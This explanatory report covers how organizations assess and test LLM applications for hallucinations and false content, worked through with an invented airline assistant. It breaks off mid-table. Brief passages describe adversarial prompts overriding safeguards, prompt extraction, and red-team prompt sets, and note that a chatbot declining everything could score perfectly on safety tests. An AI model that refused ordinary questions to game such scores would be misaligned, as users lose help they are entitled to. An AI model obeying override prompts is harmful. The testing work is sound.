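# Responsible AI assessments and the control of false content, hallucinations and unanticipated outcomes in large language models

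## What hallucinations and unanticipated outcomes are, and what an assessment does

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on a very large body of human writing and produces text by predicting it. Companies and public bodies build these models into products that answer customers, summarize records and draft letters. These products sometimes write fluent but false text, which most people call hallucination. They also sometimes have effects that nobody on the project anticipated. Organizations deal with both through a responsible AI assessment, which is a structured examination of a system's risks, with tests and a recorded decision. They carry it out before release and repeat it afterwards.

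*Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems* (Patro, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses "responsible AI" to mean the design, development, deployment and use of AI that is ethical, trustworthy and consistent with human values and the law. Truthfulness is one of the eight principles it lists, along with others such as fairness, privacy and safety. Systems have improved on truthfulness. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), which announces this year's international review of AI safety research, describes hallucinations as less common than before but current methods of managing risk as still fallible.

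### How a model comes to state something false

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. Suppose the text so far is "The weight limit for a cabin bag is". Many web pages give a limit of 7, 8 or 10 kilograms, so those numbers get high probabilities. The sentence will be grammatical and sound like an airline's whichever of them is picked.

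The model does not look the number up at any point in that cycle. Training makes a true continuation likely when the truth appears often and consistently in the training text, as it does for the capital of France but not for one airline's baggage rule that changed last March. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards body's guide to the risks of generative AI, attributes false output to this design, in which the same statistical prediction produces accurate text on one occasion and inaccurate or inconsistent text on another. Common ways of training and scoring models also reward guessing over admitting ignorance. A confident, specific sentence is at least weak evidence of knowledge when a person writes it, but much weaker evidence when a model does. NIST also warns that a model may add invented reasoning or citations that make a wrong answer more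 persuasive.

The running example is an invented airline whose website has a help assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day. For each question, software fetches passages from the airline's own documents and the model writes an answer from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Before the airline holds back any doubtful answers, 4% of all answers, or 400 a day, contain a material false claim, meaning one that could cause a passenger to lose money, waste time or miss a flight. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* deals with a real assistant of this kind at Singapore Airlines.

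### Four ways for an answer to mislead

The invented assistant can go wrong in ways that look alike to a passenger and need quite different repairs.

It can make a statement that is *false about the world*. For example, when asked about passports, it might reply that Portugal is outside the Schengen area, the group of European countries without border checks between them. Portugal is in the area, which anyone can check without consulting airline documents.

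A model can make a statement *unsupported by the source* it was meant to follow. For example, a passenger asks an airline's assistant whether a pushchair travels free. The software retrieves passages that cover only suitcases, but the assistant answers yes. The answer may be true for this airline, but the assistant had no basis for it. Engineers call an answer grounded, or faithful, when the documents given to the model support every claim in it. A model can also contradict its source outright, which is a plainer form of the same failure. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of an article that reported US regulators' approval of an Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a summary that said they had rejected it.

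It can also *repeat a wrong source faithfully*. The airline cut its cabin limit from 10 kilograms to 8 and nobody updated the baggage page, so the assistant answers 10. The answer is fully grounded in the page, so a better model would give the same wrong answer, and the page's owner has to fix it. *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, by Whitman, Atkinson and Garland, notes this risk in a 2024 pilot chatbot for New Zealand government information, which depends on some of its stakeholders to keep their data true and correct.

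An answer can also mislead by omission. For example, a passenger who flies tomorrow asks about refunds, and the assistant replies that customers may cancel free of charge within 24 hours of booking. The rule applies only to bookings made at least a week before departure, so the passenger loses the fare. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm* classifies such answers as incomplete output, which is technically correct but lacks the context needed for safe use, and notes that people may act on a partial answer as though it were complete.

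*False content* is any untrue statement in an output, whatever its cause. It includes the Schengen answer, the outdated weight limit, and false premises the assistant accepts from a user, such as a passenger's "since you no longer charge for changes". *Hallucination* is narrower and means fluent output that is false about the world or unsupported by the source it was meant to follow. The answer of 10 kilograms is false content but not a hallucination, because the assistant followed the baggage page, as it was meant to. The refund answer is neither, so it is not among the 400, and an airline that tracks only that number will miss it.

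### One word, several definitions

NIST prefers the word *confabulation*, which it defines as the "production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. The term also covers output that departs from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts the system's earlier statements in the same conversation. Some commenters on NIST's guide objected that "hallucination" suggests a mind that perceives things.

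Changing the term has not settled what counts as a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model receives a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general knowledge questions would call it correct. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, keeps both standards. It uses "factuality hallucination" for output that conflicts with real-world facts and "faithfulness hallucination" for output that conflicts with what the model received.

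Liu and colleagues recommend that every tester write down three things before counting anything: what counts as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. At the invented airline, the answer "10 kilograms" passes if testers take the documents as they stand as their ground truth (the answers they accept as correct), but fails if they use the rules in force at the check-in desk. Both scores are useful, since the first tests the assistant and the second tests the service passengers get. If a report gives a single "hallucination rate" without naming the standard, it could be either score.

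Researchers are no more consistent than vendors in how they define hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers from five leading conferences with the word in their titles. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that confident errors should be distinguished from answers that admit doubt, but four reported doing so in their own work. The distinction matters when comparing products, because without it an assistant that replies "I am not sure" scores no better than one that makes something up.

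Kim and colleagues also use "confabulation" more narrowly than NIST does. They reword the question (about ten times in their recommended procedure) and vary the instructions. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. They call it a confabulation only if every version produces a confident wrong answer. NIST's term covers both kinds of error, so a reader who sees "confabulation" in a test report needs to check which definition applies.

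### Outcomes that nobody listed

An *unanticipated outcome* is a behavior or effect of a system that its assessors had not listed as a risk before release. It can occur even when everything the system says is true, in which case fact-checking would not catch it. For example, on a stormy night the invented assistant might correctly tell several hundred passengers within an hour that the desk in the transfer hall rebooks missed connections, and the resulting queue might block the hall.

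Microsoft's guide to its impact assessment form (2022) describes an imaginary hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay, so that staff can allocate beds. Insurers could use the predictions to refuse payment for stays that run longer than predicted, and this harm could occur even if the predictions were very accurate. In the example, the team thinks of this risk during a brainstorming session and writes it down, which makes it a foreseen risk. Whether an outcome counts as unanticipated depends on what the team has listed, so a team can reduce its number of unanticipated outcomes by writing a longer list without making anyone safer.

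Still, the list determines where people look, and it can be short. In the GovGPT assessment, the summary table of potential harms has a single entry, biased information in the outputs, although other parts of the form mention possible incorrect answers and false outputs that people might share online. (Officials withheld the separate table of stakeholders and harms from the public copy.) The assessors also classed the setting as simple, which in Microsoft's form means limited kinds of input and few surprises, even though the system was a public chatbot that took free-text questions from anyone in the country.

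Such lists are hard to complete for language models. Patro and colleagues describe this in terms of degrees of freedom in output, roughly the number of ways an answer can vary for a given input. Assessors can think through what happens when each of a spam filter's two possible outputs is wrong, but they can't do the same for every output of a system that writes free text. NIST acknowledges that some risks of generative AI are unknown and therefore hard to scope or evaluate. It also lists over-reliance, people's habit of trusting a system more than it deserves, as a risk separate from confabulation. An assistant that is nearly always right may well make over-reliance worse.

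### The model and the application

The *model* is the trained program that takes in text and produces more text, and the *application* is the whole product built around it. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists the usual parts of an application in its voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026): a filter that screens questions, standing instructions that set the tone and limits, a store of documents, the model, and a filter that screens answers.

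Any of these parts can spoil the output of an excellent model. In the invented airline, the search might fetch the domestic baggage page for an international trip, or an instruction to keep answers brief might make the assistant leave out the one important condition on a refund. The parts can also help, as when current documents supply a fact that wasn't in the model's training data. A developer's published test scores give the airline some idea of what to expect from a model, but the airline can't work out its assistant's error rate from them, because the tests didn't include its documents, instructions or passengers. The 4% error rate is for the whole application, and it could change if the airline switched models or, just as easily, if somebody edited a web page.

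Most testing work has nonetheless focused on models rather than applications. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a pilot that tried to fill this gap by matching 17 organizations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. One of the applications was Changi Airport's chatbot for travelers, which is similar to the invented assistant. IMDA, which drew on the pilot, recommends testing an application's final answers first, without examining how it produced them, and then testing its parts. Testing the parts is useful even when the answers look good, because an application can fetch irrelevant documents and still give a correct answer by luck, and a tester who sees only the answer will miss the problem.

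### What goes into an assessment and what comes out

An assessment begins by describing how the system will be used. Under Microsoft's guide, teams state who will use the system, for what and where. They then sort every other use they can think of into misuse and unsupported uses, which are uses they did not design or test for. The airline might write that passengers will use the system before and during a trip to ask about the airline's own rules. It would list advice on whether someone is fit to fly after surgery as an unsupported use, although passengers will still ask for it.

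Assessors next rate the risk of each failure by combining how likely it is with how bad it would be, and then they test the system. IMDA advises organizations to set the result a system must reach for release before they run the tests, so that nobody can change it after seeing the scores. The assessment ends with a decision to release, repair or stop the system, signed by a named person with the reasons recorded, and a plan for monitoring the system once it runs. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), has much the same structure, with separate clauses on responsibilities, thresholds, recording, approval and review.

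Many organizations do the paperwork and the testing separately, so the paperwork can go ahead without the testing. In the fitness-for-purpose field of Microsoft's form, the GovGPT team described how much easier the tool would make it to find government services, but gave no measured error rate. A form completed this way records what a team expects of its system and gives a reviewer little to check.

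The GovGPT form also shows who usually takes part. A chief information security officer, a solutions lead and a business analyst wrote it for review by a head of AI and a senior lawyer. Larger companies add layers. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a case in which a designated "champ" gathered the facts with the product team and a central office. Cases that have no precedent or need more expertise go on to a panel of specialists. IMDA would add subject experts to help write the test questions, which at the airline means people who know the fare rules. Independence is the weak point, because the GovGPT form makes the project team, including the form's own authors, fully responsible for the tool's safety and for deciding whether to continue it.

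Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template* opens with a notice that the assessment cannot certify the complete safety or fairness of a system, and that its purpose is to record findings and produce tasks for the developers. Microsoft's internal standard requires a first version of the assessment early in development, approval before building starts, and an update at least once a year, before each new stage of release, and whenever the team adds an intended use. If the invented airline let its assistant change bookings as well as answer questions, that would be a new intended use, and an error about the fare rules could then lead the assistant to cancel a customer's seat.

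## Judging the risk and setting a pass mark

The first half of an assessment takes place mostly on paper. It starts with listing the uses and ends with setting a pass mark and choosing who makes the final decision on release.

Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, distinguish three words that people often use interchangeably. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as a swimming pool. A *harm* is the damage itself, such as a drowning. A *risk* combines the likelihood that the hazard causes harm with the size of the harm, and NIST defines it similarly. By these definitions, a model's tendency to write false sentences is a hazard, and the size of the risk depends on how people use the model, so an assessor has to start with the uses. False statements are a serious risk when people ask about politics and perhaps a small one when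 they are writing fiction.

### From uses to failures

IMDA names five risks that commonly affect applications built on language models: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content such as hate speech, leaks of sensitive data, and adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to override an application's safeguards. A team can start from a full list like this and remove what does not apply, or it can start from whatever would harm the organization and the people affected. IMDA considers starting from the full list more reassuring when the stakes are high. Starting from the harms is faster, but the team may have to justify its choices afterwards.

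IMDA uses the example of a medical chatbot for internal use. The team lists the common uses, which are summarizing a patient's history and giving triage advice (what care a patient needs), and checks each against the five risks. A summary can leave out something important or include a condition the patient never had. Triage advice can misread the symptoms or be biased, for instance by consistently recommending a lower level of care for some groups of patients. IMDA treats data leaks and adversarial prompts as lesser concerns because outsiders cannot reach the chatbot. A small change in the described use can invalidate much of this analysis, and the team would need to reassess both risks if the owner later opened the chatbot to patients.

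The same steps helped CREX, a startup whose platform estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills. CREX ranked wrong emissions figures as its top risk because its customers pay for accurate ones. It also listed the risk that people might prompt the system into reporting zero emissions. At Singapore Airlines, Resaro rated the severity and likelihood of risks before designing any tests, so it concentrated on inaccurate or incomplete answers.

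Derczynski and Kirk's group propose recording each risk on a card that other teams can reuse. Each card names and describes one risk, places it in published lists of harms, and shows which groups could suffer which kinds of harm. It also gives a sample prompt with the harmful output. The field listing what must happen before the output does harm is especially useful for false content. For example, on their card for prompt extraction, in which a model reveals its hidden instructions, harm occurs only if an outsider obtains the real instructions, recognizes them as real and acts on them.

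The invented airline can fill in that field for its own assistant. A false answer about refunds does no harm until a passenger relies on it, and the passenger may see the correct rule on the payment page first. If the assistant wrongly says that no visa is needed, check-in staff at the airport will probably catch the mistake, but by then it is too late to apply for one. Both answers are false content, but only the refund error has a good chance of being caught in time to prevent the loss.

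Organizations still need to adapt shared cards and lists to their own circumstances. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) presents a framework that begins with principles for writing a customized list of risks. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested it in an internal pilot. A general list would include "inaccuracy" as a risk for the airline, but the airline's own staff would have to add that fare rules change every season and that passengers confuse booking dates with travel dates.

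### Rating severity and likelihood

To judge severity, IMDA advises teams to consider the application's field, with health, safety and emergencies ranked highest, and who bears the consequences of a failure. Those people may never use the system themselves, as when a doctor's diagnosis tool makes an error that affects a patient. Severity rises when the application affects children, elderly people or others in a vulnerable position, when it is open to the public, and when it connects to other systems through which a failure could spread.

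Likelihood rises when outputs trigger actions without a person checking them, or when there are too many outputs to check properly. Open-ended questions and tasks that require several steps of reasoning also raise it. Fine-tuning, which means further training a model on an organization's own data, can raise it by eroding the developer's safeguards. The invented airline's assistant has most of these risk factors. It answers 10,000 free-text questions a day from the public, and no employee reads the answers before passengers do.

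The airline's team might record three of its ratings like this. All the entries are invented.

| Use | Failure | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking baggage rules | Wrong weight limit | Low: a fee at the airport | High: the page is out of date |
| Asking about refunds | Promise of a refund that the fare rules exclude | Medium: about $200 | Medium: the rules have many exceptions |
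| Asking about entry requirements | "No visa needed" when the passenger needs one | High: refused boarding and a lost trip | Low: few passengers ask |

Many organizations turn such ratings into numbers and multiply them. If low, medium and high are 1, 2 and 3, refunds score 4, while baggage and entry requirements both score 3. A lost trip then ranks equal to a baggage fee and below a refund dispute. But the ratings only give an order, and the table does not establish that a lost trip is only three times as bad as a fee. Using the scores to decide what to look at first will do little harm, but a team should not use them to decide which risks it can tolerate.

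Money is a better measure where it fits. Suppose a tenth of the 400 false answers a day concern refunds, and each costs a passenger $200 when acted on. The loss is then at most 40 × $200, or $8,000 a day. The real loss would be lower, since some passengers will check the rule or never cancel. On paper the team can only estimate these inputs, but the finance department can look up whether $200 is a typical fare, while nobody can check a rating of "medium" this way. The $8,000 excludes the other 360 false answers, as well as the refund answers that mislead by omission, which are not counted in the 400. Money would also be of little help in judging false answers about entry requirements, which might cause a passenger to miss a funeral.

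IMDA reports that organizations generally treat a risk as material, and so worth serious testing, if a bad output could damage their reputation or get them into legal trouble. Both criteria concern harm to the organization, so they would exclude a $200 loss to an airline passenger who never complains. IMDA also includes effects on people's safety and life opportunities, but a lost fare is neither, so the airline would have to decide for itself that such losses count.

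### How much testing is due

When the stakes are higher, a team needs more confidence in the results, which it can get by testing more widely or more thoroughly. Wider testing covers more topics, more kinds of user and more difficult questions. Thorough testing means asking about the same topic in many slightly different ways and repeating each question, because answers can vary between runs. IMDA suggests looking at the worst run as well as the average. A team that cannot repeat everything can run the full set once and repeat only the borderline cases. IMDA considers a small test prudent even for a risk that looks immaterial.

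If an application fails on 1% of questions, the chance that it answers 300 independent questions without a failure is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So 300 answers without a failure are fairly good evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%, provided the questions resemble those real users ask, but they do not show that it is zero. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 answers without a failure. Deciding whether an answer counts as a failure is a separate and difficult problem.

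### Hard gates and comparisons

A pass mark, or threshold, is the test result a system must reach for release. Fixing it before testing keeps the team from changing it afterwards to fit the result. For example, a team that has promised a launch on Monday and measures a 1.4% failure rate on Friday may be tempted to decide that 1.5% was a reasonable limit all along. IMDA points out that fixing the pass mark first also makes the team think explicitly about which failures it can accept.

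Some failures should have a *hard gate*, a pass mark that allows no known failure. IMDA reserves hard gates for severe or irreversible harms, including unlawful content and topics such as self-harm. A regulation can also impose a fixed mark. An application passes a hard gate if it produces no failure on the test questions, or if its developers repair every failure they find and test again, but it may still fail on a question nobody tried.

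Where no absolute mark suggests itself, a team can compare the application with something else:

- *Human performance* is a natural comparison when the application takes over work that employees did before. Few organizations know how often their employees are wrong, though, so they may have to measure that first. The errors also spread differently. A phone agent who misremembers the refund rule misleads that agent's callers, while an assistant working from one bad page can mislead everyone who asks.
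- *The earlier version* is a cheap comparison, because the team already has its scores. A new version that matches it is no worse, which is reassuring only if the old one was good enough.
- *The base model*, meaning the model before anyone built an application around it, is useful for checking that the builders have not weakened its safeguards. It is nearly useless for the airline's facts. A base model that has never seen the current fare rules is easy to beat.

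IMDA also lists competing products and, for a new kind of application, a quick trial on part of the test set. Published rankings, however, mostly compare models rather than products. A trial can undermine the purpose of fixing the mark in advance. If the invented airline ran one, found an error rate of 4% and set its mark there, it would have chosen the mark after seeing the results.

The airline instead sets its pass mark at no more than 1% of answers containing a material false claim. It adds a hard gate on entry requirements, so a single false answer about a visa or passport in the tests blocks release. The assistant fails with its rate of 4%. Even at 1% it would give 100 false answers a day, and if refunds made up the same share of them as before, up to $2,000 a day would still be at stake. The airline accepts this in exchange for instant answers to the other 9,900 questions. Another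 airline could reasonably decide otherwise, and no formula would settle which of them was right.

IMDA recommends reading the failed cases before accepting a passing score, because a score of 99% can hide a remaining 1% of critical failures. If the failures are worse than expected, the team should tighten the pass mark. The team may also relax the mark, but only if it justifies the change in writing and with evidence; a score close to the mark is not enough. For example, a looser mark for refunds might be defensible if the airline committed to paying any refund its assistant wrongly promised, because passengers would no longer bear the loss.

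### What a default of 95% leaves open

GovTech's *Litmus*, which the agency labels a proof of concept, is a service for testing public-sector AI applications. According to IMDA, it offers 1,600 prompts meant to provoke unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate responses from government chatbots, in categories that include security, specialized advice and political content. By default, an application passes if 95% of its responses are safe, so it can give 80 unsafe responses to the full set and still pass. Agencies can change the pass mark.

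IMDA defends the default as a realistic balance. It argues that most users mean no harm and will not attack a chatbot persistently, though a few skilled people will, and that no application can withstand every inventive attack. These are good reasons for allowing some failures, but they do not explain why the allowance should be 5% rather than 2% or 10%.

An overall score also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. If one category contained 400 of the prompts, all 80 failures could be in it, and the application would pass comfortably despite being unsafe on a fifth of that category. The score doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use either, because the prompts are deliberately provocative, while most citizens ask routine questions such as when an office opens. Because the score measures only safety, a chatbot that gave the wrong opening hours could pass, and one that declined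 to answer anything would presumably get full marks.

IMDA deals with part of this through an exception. Harmful specialized advice, or output that could mislead citizens, requires investigation and repair after even one failure, whatever the overall score. This exception is very broad for a chatbot whose whole job is to inform citizens, because misleading them is the main harm it can do. An agency that took the wording seriously would have to investigate and repair much of what the 95% pass mark seemed to tolerate.

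### How organizations describe their own practice

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) covers the early steps in detail. For each intended use, a team lists everyone affected and the benefits and harms to each. The team also describes predictable failures and their effects on people, then rates the difficulty of the task, the role of human overseers and the unpredictability of the setting by choosing the closest of several written descriptions. The template includes three questions to identify what Microsoft calls sensitive uses, in which the system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Under Microsoft's internal standard, teams must report such uses to its Office of Responsible AI.

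The template has no field for a pass mark. It refers teams to separate reliability and safety goals that they have to meet during development, so any numerical limit would have to come from that later work. When reviewers sign off, they confirm that the document benefited from collaboration and a range of expertise, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The accounting and consulting firm EY suggests limits that vary by type of work. *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, by Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues (January 2026), puts them at fewer than one unsupported claim per 1,000 outputs for audit, up to five for tax and up to ten for consulting. Audit outputs should also show their sources at least 98% of the time, and staff should correct errors within 24 hours. The order of the limits makes sense because audit work feeds into regulated financial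 disclosures, while a consultant usually interprets the output before a client relies on it. Counting claims is stricter than the airline's method, because a long report with six unsupported claims counts six times, whereas the airline would count one bad answer.

These figures come from a table headed "Hypothetical metrics and SLAs" (service-level agreements, or promised standards of service), and the chapter on how the firm would organize the work describes a "proposed" arrangement. The figures are therefore not evidence of what EY achieves or even demands, and the paper reports no measured error rates for EY's own systems. Like Microsoft's template, the paper is a self-description, since its writers work in the functions responsible for reviewing and deploying AI at the firm.

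NIST's guide offers voluntary suggestions rather than a description of what organizations do, and labels each with the risks it addresses. Under confabulation, its term for false output, NIST suggests setting minimum performance thresholds and reviewing them as part of the decision to release. It suggests considering a model's benchmark results before adapting it or connecting it to documents, and checking the sources and citations in outputs before and after release. It warns against inferring a system's general performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. It also suggests estimating measurement error and observing the system in real conditions, which may reveal problems that controlled tests missed.

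NIST sets no number for the threshold, which is reasonable in a guide meant for every industry, but an organization could therefore follow the suggestion exactly with a pass mark of 60%. Microsoft leaves the number to a later stage, EY's numbers are hypothetical, and IMDA says each organization must find its own. Someone inside the organization has to choose the number, so it matters a good deal who that is.

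### Who decides

NIST suggests sharing test results with the people with authority to release the system. In a large company, the testers and the person who approves the launch may never meet. NIST also suggests that a model's developers should not run structured feedback exercises on it, such as organized attempts to make it fail.

EY's paper includes a template for dividing up responsibility. For evaluation, a system's technical owner does the work, its business owner is accountable for the result, the risk department is consulted, and other stakeholders are informed. It makes sense to hold the business owner accountable, because that person has the power to fix things. But the business owner also usually gains most from a launch, and the risk department can't stop one if it is only consulted. The invented airline could give the decision to its head of customer service, who will have to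 deal with the complaints, and give its compliance officer a veto wherever a hard gate applies.

Neither arrangement makes the assessment independent. Derczynski and colleagues believe an organization always has a conflict of interest when it assesses a model it provides. They think standard methods and openness about the process can reduce the conflict but not remove it.

### Are the ratings just opinions?

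This process rests on subjective judgments. Two competent people can rate the same false refund answer differently, one as low risk and the other as medium. Derczynski and colleagues accept that assessors' backgrounds may affect their judgments of risk. An organization that wants to launch also has an incentive to prefer the lower rating, and putting that rating in a table with a score beside it makes a guess look like a finding.

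Replacing judgment with automatic scores would not solve the problem. Derczynski and colleagues point out that automatic detectors of harmful text also rely on the judgments of whoever defined "toxic" and labeled the examples, and that these judgments are often harder to see. Some detectors marked every message containing "toot" as profane, a mistake people discovered when they used the detectors on Mastodon, a social network. A detector will keep producing scores after its data are out of date, and the scores won't show that anything is wrong. The airline's 1% depends on judgment too, because someone had to decide which false claims are material.

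Putting a rating in writing lets people who did not make it challenge it. One example is the form for New Zealand's GovGPT chatbot, which officials released under the country's freedom of information law. Whitman and colleagues rated the chatbot's task as moderately complex, but Microsoft's own example of a *complex* task, printed on the same page, is a system that writes prose in response to users' prompts, as GovGPT does. Whitman and colleagues also answered that the chatbot could not affect anyone's access to services or social welfare benefits, yet one of the ready-made questions on its opening page was "what benefits am I entitled to as a business owner?" They said a requirement for systems that inform people's decisions did not apply because the outputs were not advice, although they had written earlier in the form that members of the public might act on them.

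Anyone with the form can find these problems in an hour, without inside knowledge or technical skill. That is an advantage over a decision made in a meeting and never recorded. But the sign-off table in the released copy is empty, with no reviewer's name or comments, and the form contains no sign that anyone challenged the assessment before the launch.

Challenges of this kind also work best where the form supplies a definition to check against, but no form can define how much worse a missed funeral is than a lost fare. For such judgments, Derczynski and colleagues recommend involving the people at risk, recording who the assessors were, and allowing several cards on the same harm when people disagree about it. At the airline, passengers who need visas for most of their trips would probably rate a wrong answer about entry requirements higher than a project team who can enter most countries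 without a visa would. The airline would learn this only by asking them, and unless a law or a regulator requires it to publish its ratings, those passengers would have no other way to object.

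## Measuring false content before release

To pass the invented airline's test, its assistant can make a material false claim in at most 1% of answers. To check this, the airline has to ask the assistant many questions, compare its answers with the correct ones and count the failures. A mistake in any step can easily move the result by more than one percentage point.

### Questions and an answer key

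IMDA recommends testing the questions that users ask most often and those where a wrong answer would do the most damage. It suggests 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. The questions should be worded the way people type them, such as a passenger's "can i bring my sons scooter" rather than "What is the policy on recreational wheeled devices?"

Each question also needs a ground truth. Writing thousands of questions and answers by hand is slow, so a team may have a language model write both from passages in the organization's own documents. Each passage also serves as a record of what the search should retrieve.

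It also misses errors in the source documents. An answer key made from the airline's outdated baggage page will contain the same mistake as the assistant's answer, so the test will record a success. Staff who know the current rules therefore have to check the key, which is probably a better use of their time than inventing questions. A smaller problem arises when two pages give the same rule and the search fetches the one that the key doesn't list, because the test then counts a correct result as a failure.

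### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Software can grade a multiple-choice test by looking for an exact match. Free text is harder to grade, and counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer can score a false answer above a correct one. If the reference is "The cabin bag limit is 8 kilograms", the false answer "The cabin bag limit is 10 kilograms" shares six of its seven words, while the correct answer "You may carry eight kilos on board" shares none. Testers therefore often use a judge model, a language model that compares the meaning of the answer with that of the reference.

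A long answer can be partly right, so testers first split it into single claims. A sentence that tells travelers they need a visa and a passport valid for six months makes two claims, and either could be false on its own. A language model can do the splitting. The judge then works in both directions:

- *Precision* is the share of claims in the answer that the ground truth supports.
- *Recall*, or completeness, is the share of claims in the ground truth that appear in the answer.
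- *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low.

Take the invented airline's rule on free cancellation again, which consists of the 24-hour limit and the one-week condition. Here are two possible answers.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the 24 hours and leaves out the condition | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 67% |
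| Gives both parts and adds two invented promises | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 67% |

The two answers have the same F1 score, although one omits something true and the other adds something false. A team that reports only F1 can't tell which problem it has. Recall at least reflects the misleading omission, which the airline's count of 400 false answers a day leaves out.

IMDA suggests that a question-answering product may reasonably prioritize precision, since users can ask again if an answer is incomplete. But this depends on users noticing that something is missing, and a passenger who flies tomorrow and reads "free of charge within 24 hours" has no reason to think the answer is incomplete.

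A low precision score can also overstate how much false content a model produces. Under the scoring rule that Resaro used for Singapore Airlines, an answer should contain only the information in the ground truth, so a true and harmless extra remark lowers precision as much as an invented one. A reviewer therefore has to read the failed answers to determine which ones contain false content.

The error rate also depends on whether answers or claims are counted. Suppose each of the invented assistant's 10,000 daily answers makes five claims, and each of the 400 bad answers contains one false claim. Then 400 of 50,000 claims are false, and the airline could truthfully report either that 99.2% of claims are correct or that 4% of answers are wrong. The airline bases its pass mark on answers because a single false claim can cost a passenger money.

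### Checking answers against the documents alone

Testers can measure grounding when they have no answer key, either because the policies change too often to maintain one or because many answers would be acceptable. They give a judge model the answer and the passages the assistant received, and the judge checks whether the passages support each claim. The grounding score is the share of claims the judge finds supported.

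The pushchair answer fails this test, but the outdated answer of 10 kilograms passes. The 99% grounding score a vendor advertises therefore does not measure whether the documents are right.

Summaries need a test of completeness as well as grounding, because a summary can be faithful in every sentence and still leave out the main point. One method, from the open-source toolkit RAGAS, picks out key phrases in the source, such as people, organizations and places, generates questions about them and has a model answer those questions from the summary alone. A higher share of correct answers indicates a more complete summary. As IMDA points out, a summary that copied the source word for word would score perfectly on both tests, so testers may want to measure length too.

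No single measure covers everything, so careful teams use several. The Singapore Academy of Law and IMDA used three to test a tool that summarizes court judgments. They used word overlap to check the legal phrasing and compared each sentence with the judgment to check the facts. Human readers then looked for subtle errors that the automatic methods might miss.

### Questions the documents cannot answer

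An assistant that answers from documents should say when they don't contain the answer. Testing this used to require people to read each reply and decide whether the documents supported it. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) presents a method and a free software library, KnowOrNot, that avoid most of this work by deliberately leaving the answer out of the documents.

The software breaks the documents into single facts and has a language model write one question and answer for each. It discards questions that are too similar, so that ideally only one fact can answer each remaining question. Then it removes only that fact and asks the assistant the question, which the assistant should decline to answer. A judge model only has to decide whether the assistant declined, which is much easier than deciding whether an answer is true.

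Foo and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 331 questions about Singapore's immigration, pension, health insurance and driving rules. With a basic instruction and no documents, the model declined to answer only 1.8% of the questions. With a strict instruction to rely on the documents and a search that fetched the five most similar entries, it declined 60.7%, and only 33% of the answers it did give were fully or partly correct. Multiplying the share of questions answered by the share of those answers that were mostly incorrect shows that mostly incorrect answers fell from about 75% to about 26% of all questions.

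GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these percentages don't describe current models. The differences between subjects are more useful. In the same strict setup, the model declined 84% of the driving questions but only 51% of the pension questions, so a team that tested only one subject would have badly misjudged the other.

The invented airline could delete its pushchair rule from a test copy of the documents and ask the assistant whether a pushchair travels free. It would have to run this test alongside the ordinary one, because an assistant that declined every question would get a perfect score on this one. IMDA also recommends testing with questions just outside an application's subject. For a flight-booking assistant, these might be requests to book a hotel or to cancel someone else's ticket.

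### How Resaro tested Singapore Airlines' assistant

The Singapore Airlines test combined several of these methods on a real product. The assistant on the airline's public website answers travel questions from the airline's curated documents, without searching the web. The airline gave Resaro questions that its business units had already supplied for internal testing, along with the correct answers and the documents that the assistant's document search should have found.

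Resaro used a language model to generate more questions and answers. It also altered the airline's questions with synonyms and misspellings to test whether the assistant could handle the way people really write. The alterations imitated ordinary users rather than attackers, because other safeguards dealt with attacks. About two thirds of the final 2,800 questions were fully synthetic, and the rest were altered versions of the airline's questions. On that breakdown, every question was at least partly synthetic, so the test could have missed questions that passengers ask but neither the staff nor a language model thought of.

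In the first stage, Resaro scored the final answers. A language model split the assistant's answers and the ground truth into claims, and a judge model checked each against the other to produce precision, recall and F1 scores. In the second stage, Resaro scored the parts of the application to find where errors arose. It measured whether the retrieved documents supported the answer (faithfulness), what share of the retrieved documents were relevant (retrieval precision) and what share of the necessary documents the search found (retrieval recall). It ran both stages on unaltered and altered questions.

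Reading the two sets of scores together points to the likely fault:

| Problem in the final answers | Component scores | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are not in the ground truth | Low faithfulness | The model adds things the documents do not support |
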